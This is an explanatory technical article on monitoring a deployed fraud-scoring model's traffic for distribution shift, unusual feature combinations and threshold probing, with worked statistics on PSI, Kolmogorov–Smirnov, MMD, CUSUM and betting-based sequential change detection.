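# Monitoring a deployed model's queries for distribution shift, unusual feature combinations and threshold probing

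## What a deployed model's traffic shows, and three patterns to watch for

A deployed model is a trained statistical model that answers live queries. For example, a bank sends it the details of a payment, or a hospital sends a patient's measurements, and the model returns a score or a decision. The queries and outputs together are the model's traffic. Monitoring a model means watching this traffic for signs that its errors have become more common, or that someone is sending queries to find out where its decisions change. Operators watch traffic mainly because they have it immediately. They usually learn whether an output was right much later, and for many queries they never find out.

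Suppose a payment company runs a model that scores every card payment between 0 and 1, with higher scores for payments that look more like past frauds. The company blocks every payment that scores above 0.75 and approves the rest, so 0.75 is its decision threshold. Real products work similarly. The payment company Stripe scores payments from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those at 75 or above, according to its documentation page *Transaction risk prevention*. Worldline, another payment company, scores payments up to 100 and declines at 60 unless the merchant picks a different number.

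Working fraud systems have more parts than the example, but its single threshold is enough to show what monitors look for. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system with five layers: security checks at the terminal, hand-written rules that block payments, hand-written rules that score them, a trained model, and investigators who phone cardholders. The model ranks payments that have already gone through, and the investigators look at the riskiest. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses two thresholds, and an analyst decides the cases between them.

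### What the log holds and what it lacks

Each payment leaves a row in the company's log. A few invented rows:

| Time | Client | Features | Score | Decision | Was it fraud? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:14:02 | A | €38, groceries, shop in Belgium, PIN | 0.02 | approve | not known yet |
| 09:14:03 | B | €1,150, electronics, online | 0.88 | block | probably never known |
| 09:14:07 | C | €240, gift cards, online | 0.73 | approve | not known yet |
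| 09:14:31 | C | €260, gift cards, online | 0.78 | block | probably never known |
| 09:14:52 | C | €250, gift cards, online | 0.74 | approve | not known yet |

The client is the account that submits the payment, or several accounts that the company has linked, perhaps because they share a device. The features are the values the model uses to compute its score. A raw payment request contains few features. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues list the merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. The system then adds features from the cardholder's history, such as average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of recent purchases. It can use these to flag a payment that would be normal for another cardholder.

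The last column is often filled in late. It holds the label, which is the machine learning term for the true answer for a case, here "fraud" or "genuine". *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long labels took in a working fraud system. Only about 1% of defrauded cards had been blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and about 30% within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days, and some frauds surfaced only when cardholders reported them, weeks after the payment. *Dispute timeframes*, from Adyen, another payment company, gives cardholders 120 days in general to dispute a payment, and 540 in some cases, such as pre-orders and travel.

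Some labels never arrive. If the company blocks a payment, there is no purchase to dispute, so a wrongly blocked customer and a thwarted thief can leave identical records. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe the same gap in lending and medical screening, where labels exist only for the people the model accepted. Fraud can also go unreported, as when a card issuer resolves it internally and does not tell the card network (Stripe, *Risk setting and risk controls*). Some of the labels that do exist are guesses. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a payment counts as genuine by default if nobody disputes it within a set time, such as a month. A fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed is therefore recorded as genuine, and the next version of the model is trained on that error.

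Deng proves that even close study of the traffic cannot, in general, make up for the missing labels. The company's record so far contains all features, all scores and every label that has arrived. Because today's labels haven't arrived, that record is equally consistent with every payment approved today being honest and with every one being fraudulent. No calculation on the record can distinguish these two cases, so none can guarantee a low error rate today without an assumption about how labels change over time. Both cases are unrealistic, but the proof shows that assurance must come from outside the traffic, either from knowledge of how fraud behaves or from fresh labels.

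Companies can collect some fresh labels. In Deng's scheme, analysts check a random sample of payments, including ones the system would have handled automatically, which takes analyst time. Even these labels take a while to arrive, so the company has to rely on an assumption until they do. Stripe alters the reported score for a small subset of payments, which lets it measure how often its models are wrong. For the rest of the traffic, the operator has the first five columns of the table.

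### Three patterns

The first pattern is a distribution shift, which is any difference in distribution between current traffic as a whole and reference data, meaning past data that represent normal traffic. For example, the company might normally block one payment in 200 but block one in 80 this week. A rise in the blocked share is one of the easiest shifts to see, but the company needs reference data to recognize it as a change.

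The rise could come from an attack. In card testing, criminals make large numbers of small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Stripe tracked a wave of these attacks between February and August 2022 and at the peak blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. The rise could also come from December shopping, when people spend more and on different things, or from the arrival of a large merchant whose customers all live abroad. Another possible cause is a fault in the data pipeline, the software that collects the features and sends them to the model. If an update starts to send amounts in cents instead of euros, a €38 grocery bill reaches the model as 3,800, and scores may jump for all kinds of payments even though nobody has changed what they buy.

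Operators can easily overlook that their own settings can also raise the share of payments blocked, even when the payments stay the same. Stripe, for example, offers a control that blocks more payments while a merchant's account is under what it calls fraud pressure, then returns to the normal setting. A merchant can also switch to a stricter setting by hand. A useful log therefore records each decision with the threshold in force at the time.

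The second pattern, an unusual feature combination, can appear in a single payment. It is an input whose values are each common but rarely or never occur together. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues illustrate it with a made-up but realistic rule (the real ones are confidential) that assigns a fraud score of 0.95 when a card's previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour earlier. Many people pay on two continents in the same month or pay twice in an hour, but nobody carries a card across an ocean in an hour, so a thief may have the number. The cardholder may also have paid for lunch in Brussels and then ordered from a website whose merchant is registered in California. A clock fault that records one terminal's payments in the wrong time zone would produce the same combination in hundreds of payments on travellers' cards.

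A rule like this works only for combinations that an investigator has thought of. For the others, the company needs a way to measure how unusual a payment is. This is difficult because, with enough features, almost every payment has a combination of values that has never occurred before.

The third pattern appears across one client's payments. Client C in the table tried €240, which was approved, then €260, which was refused, and then settled on €250. All three scores lie within a few hundredths of 0.75. Probing means sending a series of related queries to learn where or how a decision changes. C can do this without seeing any scores, because approvals and refusals are informative enough. The quantity to watch is the near-threshold share, the fraction of queries whose scores fall in a fixed narrow band around the decision threshold, such as 0.70 to 0.80.

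That share should be tiny for ordinary traffic. Across millions of transactions, Worldline found that 90% of orders score below 5 out of 100 and only 2% score 30 or more. The default cut-off is 60, so a narrow band around it holds only part of that 2%, and a client with most of its payments in the band stands out.

Fraudsters' behaviour could produce such a cluster. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* describes criminals who start with payments of a couple of dollars or less and, when these pass, make gradually larger ones. If the model takes the amount into account, the scores rise towards the threshold. Many fraudsters also use scripts, and Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* describes some that try many cards at once and collect the responses. But C's three rows also fit somebody buying a wedding present who tried a smaller order after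 the first €260 one failed. A shop that sells only last-minute long-haul flights may have every payment score around 0.7 for years without anyone probing the model.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write X for a payment's features and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every pairing of the two, and it splits in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

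Here P(X) is how often each kind of payment occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely a payment with those features is to be fraud. In the other split, P(Y) is the overall rate of fraud, and P(X|Y) is how often each kind of payment occurs among frauds and among honest payments. Researchers classify distribution shifts by which factor has changed. The terminology was once inconsistent, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize it in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

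Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The calendar is a common cause. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) studied in-person card payments made in Belgium over 92 days in the spring of 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a classifier to tell which day a payment came from. Days that were easier to tell apart differed more. The days fell into four groups: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays. The classifiers compared only features, so the result shows that P(X) follows the calendar, but not whether a given purchase was as likely to be fraud on a Sunday as on a Tuesday.

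Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. If a retailer leaks its customers' card numbers and the number of thieves doubles, thieves and honest customers may each shop as they did before, but the traffic now contains twice as much fraud. More payments look like fraud, so traffic can reveal the shift through a rise in the share of payments blocked. Prati and de Faria note that common measures of accuracy change with the fraud rate, so a monitor that tracks errors may raise an alarm even though the model separates thieves from honest customers as well as before.

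Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. The same payments arrive in the same numbers, but different ones are fraudulent. For example, thieves who used to buy electronics might switch to supermarket vouchers. This would also change P(X) a little, by adding some voucher purchases. But frauds made up only about 0.2% of payments in the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, so even a complete change of tactics would be hard to spot among the legitimate payments.

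Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "covariate shift" only for problems in which the features cause the label, and "label shift" only for those in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. For the second kind of problem, they define concept shift as a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed, which fits the voucher thieves fairly well. They put card fraud in the first group because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so under their definitions label shift can never occur in a fraud model. One could just as well argue that the thief's intention comes first and shapes the purchase. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software toolkit for checking data, drops the causal condition, which seems more practical. It also warns that real events often involve all three shifts at once.

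The distinction matters for monitoring because a fixed model computes its score from X alone. If P(X) stays the same, so do the distribution of scores, the share of queries blocked and the share near the threshold. A pure concept shift can therefore make the model much less accurate without changing anything in unlabelled traffic. Covariate shift can be large and harmless, as when Sunday's shoppers replace Monday's and the model handles both well. A shift is harmful if it makes the model's errors more frequent or more serious, and its size is a poor guide to whether it does.

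Knowing the kind of shift also does not establish its cause. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that an adversary who works around a classifier can cause any of the three kinds.

### What an alert is worth

A monitor reduces the traffic to a number, using a statistical test or a simple count, and raises an alert when that number passes an alarm level. Each pattern can have innocent or hostile causes, so an alert can only start an investigation. Someone then has to check whether the decision threshold changed last night, whether a log field has suddenly gone blank, whether it is a school holiday, and whether the odd payments come from one client or all of them. These checks take up staff time, so the quality of alerts matters a lot.

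The false-positive rate is the fraction of normal cases on which a monitor raises an alert, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a case. At a rate of one in a thousand, a monitor that judges each day's traffic as one batch raises a false alarm about every three years. A monitor that judges a million payments a day individually raises about a thousand false alarms a day at the same rate.

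Alert precision is the fraction of alerts that point to something real. If investigators check 100 cards flagged by the fraud model in a day and find fraud on 40, card-level precision is 0.4. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues treat precise alerts as the model's primary goal, because investigators who see too many false alarms might ignore later alerts. The same measure applies to a monitor that watches the model.

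Detection delay is the time, or the number of queries, between a change and the alert. It should be shorter than the time labels take to reveal the change. If most confirmed frauds take up to ten days to come to light, a monitor that needs two days of traffic to detect a leak of card numbers still gives early warning, but it is far too slow for a script that tests thousands of cards in an hour.

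## Theory: comparing a batch of traffic with a reference

An operator checks for a distribution shift by taking a batch of recent traffic, such as a day's payments, and computing a number for how much it differs from the reference data. Two batches always differ a little by chance, so the operator also needs to know how large that number gets when the distribution has not changed.

Operators often start with the model's own score. *The Applied Use of Population Stability Index (PSI) in SAS® Enterprise Miner™* (Pruitt, 2010) describes how the US card issuer PREMIER Bankcard built such a check. It quotes an instructor from the software company SAS who thought most people ran it on scores rather than individual attributes. The score is convenient because it is a single number that weights the features as the model does. If the model is fixed and the distribution of scores changes, P(X) must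 have changed too.

A stable average score doesn't mean the inputs are stable. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out that in lending, two attributes can shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged. Pruitt's procedure checks the individual variables once the score has moved, so it would miss shifts that cancel out.

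### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares two histograms. The company sorts its reference scores, cuts them into bins (often ten, each with 10% of the data), and then counts how much of the new batch falls between the same cut points. If q_j is the reference share in bin j and p_j is the new share, then

PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j)

with the sum running over all B bins. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so shifts in different bins add up and never cancel. PSI is zero only if the histograms match.

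Pruitt's example compares two samples of about three million records each. The second and third bins fell from 10% to about 8% and most of the others grew slightly, which gives a PSI of about 0.013. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives a larger shift, in which one bin falls to 5%, another rises to 15%, and PSI is 0.055. If all ten bins alternate between 5% and 15%, PSI is 0.275. But if the lender merges each neighbouring pair into one bin of 20%, PSI is zero for the same borrowers, because it can't detect movement within a bin.

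### How large PSI gets by chance

Suppose nothing has changed, the reference is very large, and the new batch has n payments. Write d_j = p_j − q_j for the chance difference in bin j. When d_j is small compared with q_j, ln(p_j / q_j) is close to d_j / q_j, so

PSI ≈ Σ d_j² / q_j

The number of payments in bin j follows a binomial distribution, so the average of d_j² is q_j(1 − q_j)/n. Dividing by q_j leaves (1 − q_j)/n, and because the q_j add up to 1, the sum over all bins is

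average PSI with no shift ≈ (B − 1)/n

The full distribution is also known. n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of B − 1 squared standard normal variables. For ten bins, this gives:

| Payments in batch (n) | Average PSI with no shift | PSI that 5% of unshifted batches exceed | Chance of exceeding 0.2 with no shift |
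| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 | practically zero |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000009 | 0.000017 | practically zero |

Many operators raise an alert at 0.2. An average batch of 50 payments almost reaches that level even without a shift. These figures are for one test of one variable, and repeating the test every day or on every feature produces more false alarms.

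If the reference is a modest sample of m payments, its noise adds to the batch's, and the average becomes (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, simulated two samples of equal size with five bins and set the alarm level as though the reference had no noise. The false-positive rate was about 32% instead of the intended 5%.

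Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, recommend plotting PSI with an error band and checking that the band excludes zero before acting. In their example of weekly loan applications, PSI spiked in April 2020, when lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week. They attribute the spike to the small sample. Reporting the uncertainty is good advice, but PSI averages (B − 1)/n when nothing has changed, so zero is the wrong value to compare with. With a large reference, their formula gives a standard error of roughly √(PSI/n), so a 95% band excludes zero whenever n × PSI exceeds about 3.84. With ten bins, about 92% of unshifted batches would exceed that threshold. Comparing n × PSI with the chi-squared critical value of 16.9 instead would reduce the false-positive rate to about 5%.

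Large batches have the opposite problem, because an alarm level of 0.2 is so far above the noise that substantial shifts can stay below it. When du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a million unshifted batches at each of several sizes between 1,000 and a million, PSI never reached even 0.1. But a company with a million payments a day couldn't use the statistically correct level of 0.000017 either, since the difference between a Monday and a Tuesday would probably exceed it.

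Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, propose testing whether any bin has moved by more than a tolerance δ that the bank picks in advance. They use the sum Σ d_j² / q_j from the derivation above and set the alarm levels from a version of the chi-squared distribution that allows for shifts up to that size. This seems to suit large operators better than a test for any change at all. However, their suggested default for δ shrinks as the batch grows. With the settings from their banking examples, a million payments and ten bins would give a tolerance of 0.02 percentage points per bin, so the test would again raise alarms over tiny shifts. An operator with heavy traffic would do better to base δ on how large a change would matter.

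### Sparse bins

The chi-squared approximation assumes that each bin holds enough payments, and a common rule, which Ba repeats, is that the expected count should be at least five per bin. A batch of 50 split into ten equal bins just meets this rule. For that case, the approximation predicts that 19% of unshifted batches will reach a PSI of 0.25, but Potgieter and colleagues found 23.6% in simulation. For a batch of 100, the prediction was 0.3% and the simulated figure was 0.9%.

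Empty bins are a worse problem, because if p_j is zero, the formula contains the logarithm of zero and PSI is infinite. To avoid this, *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes an anomaly detection system for shipping, replaces any share below one in a million with one in a million. *Measuring Data Drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a page by the monitoring software vendor Fiddler AI, suggests adding a small value such as 0.01 to every share. Potgieter and colleagues drop the empty bin's term from the sum.

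How empty bins are handled can determine whether there is an alert. A bin with 2% of the reference data will be empty by chance in about 13% of batches of 100 payments. Replacing the zero share with a floor of one in a million then adds 0.198 to PSI, which is nearly the whole alarm level, although only two expected payments are missing. Adding 0.01 to each share instead makes the contribution 0.022, and dropping the term makes it zero. Operators can merge small bins, or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each histogram with the average of the two. Ba recommends this divergence when some categories are small.

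### Where 0.1 and 0.2 come from

Potgieter and colleagues trace the name "population stability index" (PSI) and its usual cut-offs to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needed no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 called for investigation, and anything higher might mean rebuilding the model. The cut-offs did not depend on the sample size or any stated error rate.

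The usual cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI), 0.1 and 0.25, seem to have spread mostly by word of mouth. PREMIER took up PSI after Federal Reserve auditors asked how it checked that its models' components were stable. In 2009 a SAS instructor sent sample code that used ten bins "just because I like the word 'decile'", with a note saying that the cut-offs "sound like what I usually hear".

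The origin of 0.2 is less clear. Bhalla's (2015) online tutorial, *Population Stability Index and Characteristic Analysis*, gives 0.1 and 0.2 without a source. When a reader asked what 0.2 was based on, another pointed to information value, a measure that lenders use to rank features by how well they separate good borrowers from bad. Information value has the same formula as PSI, but a cut-off for choosing useful features isn't necessarily a sensible one for identifying worrying shifts. Fiddler AI cites *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) for the 0.2 cut-off, although Yurdakul gives 0.25 in the abstract and complains that people use these benchmarks without reference to error rates.

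By 2026 the lower threshold, 0.2, was well established. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above it as a significant change, and Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, calls it the "standard industry setting". It remains a convention from credit scoring with no statistical derivation.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance also compares one variable at a time, but it needs no bins. For every value x, the company computes the fraction of reference scores at or below x, F_ref(x), and the same fraction for the new batch, F_cur(x). The KS distance is the largest gap between them:

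D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

If 60% of reference payments score below 0.02 but only 50% of today's do, the KS statistic D is at least 0.10. With a large reference and a continuous score, D for an unshifted batch of n payments exceeds about 1.36/√n only 5% of the time. This threshold is about 0.14 for 100 payments and 0.0014 for a million, so it adjusts to the batch size, unlike the fixed PSI cut-offs. Harbormaster counts a feature as drifted if PSI reaches 0.25, or if PSI reaches 0.1 and the KS test is significant at 5%.

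Both statistics are insensitive to changes among the high scores that lead a fraud model to block payments. Suppose the share of payments blocked rises from one in 200 to one in 80, as in the earlier example, because extra payments arrive with scores above 0.75. The largest gap between the two curves is only 0.0075, and the KS test needs about 33,000 payments to detect a gap that size. PSI over ten equal bins is about 0.0005, because all the extra payments land in a top bin that already holds 10% of traffic. Counting blocked payments reveals the change with a much smaller sample. In 2,000 payments, the company would expect 10 blocks and get about 25, which would almost never happen by chance.

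PSI gives little weight to rare categories, even when their frequency changes by more than half. A reader of Bhalla's tutorial reported real data in which the share of "yes" values in a yes-or-no variable fell from 3.2% to 1.3%, but PSI was only 0.018. The samples held 780,000 and 568,000 records, so chance could not explain the fall. For a fraud model, it therefore makes sense to directly count the payments that score above the decision threshold and those that score in a narrow band around it.

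### Comparing all features jointly

PSI and KS can both miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of a company's reference payments are small and domestic and half are large and foreign. In the new batch, half are large and domestic and half are small and foreign. Each feature still splits evenly, so its PSI is zero, even though neither combination in the new batch appears in the reference.

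Using a separate bin for every combination of features would reveal changes in how features combine, but it soon requires too many bins. Ten bins for each of 14 features make 100 trillion combinations. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) instead group the reference data into clusters and treat each cluster as one bin. The researchers represented texts as lists of several hundred numbers and found that sensitivity to a shift stopped improving much beyond six to ten clusters. The method still misses changes within a cluster, just as PSI misses changes within a bin.

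Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids bins by comparing individual payments. It needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is 1 for identical payments and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If old and new payments come from the same distribution, a new payment is on average as similar to an old one as to another new one, and the terms cancel. If each feature in the example above is coded as 0 or 1 and 2σ² is 1, payments that differ in one feature have a similarity of 0.37, and those that differ in both have a similarity of 0.14. The average similarity is 0.57 within each batch and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40.

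The company can test whether an MMD value is larger than chance would produce by pooling the two batches, shuffling the labels "old" and "new", and recomputing MMD many times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give at least the observed value. Because MMD compares every pair of payments, large batches take a lot of computation, and operators may have to use samples. Singh used 2,000 reference rows and 100 shuffles. The result depends on σ and on the scale of each feature, and a shift in one feature out of many may barely change the distances.

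A classifier two-sample test turns the comparison into a prediction problem. The company labels reference payments 0 and new payments 1, trains a classifier on some of them, and tests whether it can tell the rest apart. Lucas and colleagues did this with pairs of days in their study of Belgian card payments. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new payment a higher score than a randomly chosen reference payment. It is 0.5 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the batches perfectly. The company has to leave out dates and running transaction numbers, because they would reveal which batch a payment came from.

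The test can only detect differences that its classifier can learn. Singh uses logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, and raises an alarm at an AUC of 0.6. Without an extra term for the combination of size and country, logistic regression can't separate the two batches in the example above, and its AUC would be 0.5. A decision tree with two levels of questions could separate them perfectly. Like PSI's alarm level, the fixed level of 0.6 also doesn't adjust for batch size. With 25 new payments held back for testing and a large reference, chance alone gives an AUC of 0.6 or more about 4% of the time, but with 250 it almost never does.

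### Estimating the fraud rate from the model's outputs

All these statistics measure whether traffic has changed. Under label shift, where only the share of fraud changes, the company can also estimate the new fraud rate without new labels.

Suppose that on past labelled data the model flags 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest payments. If π is the fraction of payments that are fraudulent, the share it flags is

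flagged share = 0.80π + 0.02(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − 0.02) / 0.78

When the model flags 4% of payments, π is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. If the flagged share rises to 6%, π is 0.04/0.78, or about 5.1%. Fraud doubles although the flagged share rises by only half, because false alarms on honest payments made up almost half of the original 4%. For a model with several classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class, which the company solves together.

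With 10,000 payments, the estimate of 5.1% has a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 it is about 1.9. Estimating the fraud rate would be harder if it were about 0.2%, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report, because a doubling of fraud would then raise the flagged share only from 2.16% to 2.31%. A rise in the model's false-positive rate from 2% to 2.16% would have about the same effect.

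The larger risk is that something other than the class mix has changed. Suppose fraud stays at 2.6% but a holiday brings unusual purchases, and the model now wrongly flags 4.05% of honest payments instead of 2%. The flagged share is again 6%, so the formula again gives 5.1% fraud. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lending example that would have this effect. A model treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. When a new lender enters the market and runs a check on everyone, each customer gains an enquiry and the model rates more of them as risky, though none has become more likely to default.

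The full distribution of scores can be used to partly check the assumption that only the class mix has changed. If the assumption holds, the new histogram must be a blend of the old histograms for fraud and for honest payments. If no blend fits, the assumption is wrong, but a good fit doesn't prove it right, because unusual honest purchases can happen to get the same scores as fraud.

### Changes that leave the traffic the same

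None of these methods can detect a pure concept shift, because a change in P(Y|X) alone doesn't change the distribution of features or scores. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will still raise an alert on only 5% of batches after thieves change their tactics, and the label-shift formula will keep returning the old fraud rate. A larger batch doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of P(X).

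du Pisanie and Visagie give an economic downturn as an example. The same kinds of people may apply for loans and receive the same scores, but more of them at each score will default. The population is stable by every measure here, and the lender needs other information to find out that its model is wrong.

In the earlier example of thieves who switch from electronics to supermarket vouchers, P(X) does change slightly. If frauds are 0.2% of payments and each category holds 10% of traffic, PSI for the merchant category would be about 0.00008. A batch of a few hundred thousand payments could in principle reveal a shift that small, if nothing else had changed. The PSI between Pruitt's two samples was about 160 times as large, and the usual cut-offs class even that as little change.

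## Theory: watching an endless stream without frequent false alarms

PSI, the KS test and MMD each judge one batch, so operators repeat them every day or every hour as new traffic arrives. Suppose a company tests each day's payments at the 5% level and their distribution never changes. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A stricter test only delays false alarms. At 0.1% a day, the chance of at least one within ten years is still about 97%.

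A stricter daily test also makes small changes harder to detect, because it tests each batch separately. If a shift is slightly too small to detect on Monday, Tuesday's test doesn't use Monday's evidence. A sequential monitor carries the evidence forward from one query to the next and raises an alert when the total passes an alarm level.

### Two kinds of guarantee

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) describes two guarantees that a sequential monitor can have. The first limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. If α is 5% and 100 companies with unchanging traffic run the monitor forever, at most about five will ever see an alert. The second sets a minimum for the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before a false alarm. The daily test at the 5% level has an average run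 length of 20 days.

A monitor can't both limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to below 100% and have a finite average run length, because if some runs never end in a false alarm, the average is infinite. Limiting that probability makes sense when a false alarm would have serious consequences, such as the company switching the model off. For routine checks, occasional false alarms may be acceptable, depending on how many the staff can handle.

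A monitor can have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, one that raises an alert on the first day with probability one half, and otherwise runs for 2,000 days, has an average run length of about 1,000 days. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also prove, for their own monitors, that the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/γ, where γ is the guaranteed average run length. If γ is 1,000 days, the chance of a false alarm in the first month is at most 3%.

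### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Suppose the company finds the score that marks off the top tenth of its reference data and watches how often new payments exceed it. It wants to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. For each payment, it adds the logarithm of how much likelier the observation is at the new rate than at the old one. A high score adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, and any other score adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118. The total never goes below zero:

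S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(likelihood ratio))

On unchanged traffic, the steps average −0.037, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change, they average +0.044 and the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, the total would fall far below zero during a long period without change, and would first have to climb back once a change occurred.

An alarm level of ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. If γ is 1,000, the alarm level is 6.9 and the total takes about 156 payments to reach it after the change. But at a company with a million payments a day, this guarantee allows a thousand false alarms a day. To guarantee an average of 100 days between them, γ has to be 100 million. This raises the alarm level to only 18.4 and the detection delay to about 415 payments, which arrive in well under a minute. The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so a much longer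 run length adds little delay.

CUSUM's weakness is that the company has to choose the two rates in advance. The steps average less than zero until the rate of high scores reaches about 14.5%. If the rate rises from 10% to only 14%, the average is still slightly negative, and CUSUM will probably take a very long time to raise an alert.

### Testing by betting

The same calculation can be described as a betting game. The company starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each payment that the traffic has changed. Each observation multiplies the wealth by a factor, and the company must set the possible factors beforehand so that their mean is at most 1 if the traffic has not changed. In the example, a high score doubles the wealth and any other score multiplies it by 0.889. At the old rate of high scores, the mean factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the bet is fair.

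Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α to at most α when nothing has changed. For an α of 5%, the alarm level is 20. Suppose many gamblers play this fair game and each stops on reaching 20. Their average wealth can't exceed the 1 they started with. If more than 5% of them reached 20, their wealth alone would push the average above 1. The limit holds however long the company watches and however often it checks.

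If the true rate moves to 0.2, the logarithm of wealth grows by 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889, or about 0.044, per query. Wealth reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches 3.0, which takes about 67 queries. If the rate instead falls to 0.05, wealth shrinks and the change goes undetected. To detect a fall as well, the company can bet half its wealth on a rise and half on a fall. The combined bet is still fair, but detecting a rise takes about 16 more queries because only half the wealth is bet on it.

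The figure of 67 applies when the change comes at the very start. During quiet traffic, log wealth falls by about 0.037 per query, and later gains have to make up this loss. Two methods get around this problem by continually starting new bets.

The company can divide its initial unit of wealth among bets that start at different queries. The total is still 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives the bet that starts at query s a share that shrinks slightly faster than 1/s. Alternatively, the company can put another unit of wealth into a new bet at every query. This gives up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm but guarantees a minimum average run length. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) calls a process with this guarantee an e-detector.

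The table shows roughly how many queries each approach needs in the example:

| Quiet queries before the change | One bet from the start (α = 5%) | Initial wealth divided among start times (α = 5%) | CUSUM (average run length of 100 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67 | 90 | 415 |
| 1,000 | 890 | 320 | up to 415 |
| 1,000,000 | 830,000 | 510 | up to 415 |

The e-detector's guarantee has a short proof. If the alarm level is 1/α, the total wealth at an alert is at least 1/α. The bets are fair, so the expected total can't exceed the expected number of units paid in, which is one per query. The expected number of queries before a false alarm is therefore at least 1/α. The total over all bets is known as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and it needs only one multiplication per query:

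M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × factor_t

CUSUM uses the wealth of the best single bet instead of the total. That wealth never exceeds the total, so CUSUM has the same guarantee.

Dividing the initial wealth makes the detection delay grow with the logarithm of the quiet period. Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm can avoid this growth, even if it uses the exact distributions before and after the change.

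### Conformal test martingales

The bets above are fair only if the company knows that exactly 10% of normal payments score above its cut-off. A conformal test martingale removes this requirement by ranking each new score among all the scores so far. ("Martingale" is the mathematical term for wealth in a fair game.) If the traffic is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same payments is equally likely, and the company breaks ties at random, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank. A bet that pays 2 when the newest score ranks in the top tenth, and 0.889 otherwise, is then fair whatever the distribution of scores.

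The drawback is that scores from after a change join the pool and make later ones look normal. Suppose the share of high scores rises from 10% to 20% after 100 quiet queries. At first, a new score has a 20% chance of ranking in the top tenth, but each high score that joins the pool makes the top tenth harder to reach. If the extra high scores are distributed like the old ones, the chance falls to the break-even rate of 14.5% after 60 queries. By then the wealth has typically grown about threefold since the change, far short of 20, and it then starts to shrink. If the change comes after 1,000 quiet queries instead, the old scores dilute the new ones for longer, and the bet stays profitable for about 600 queries.

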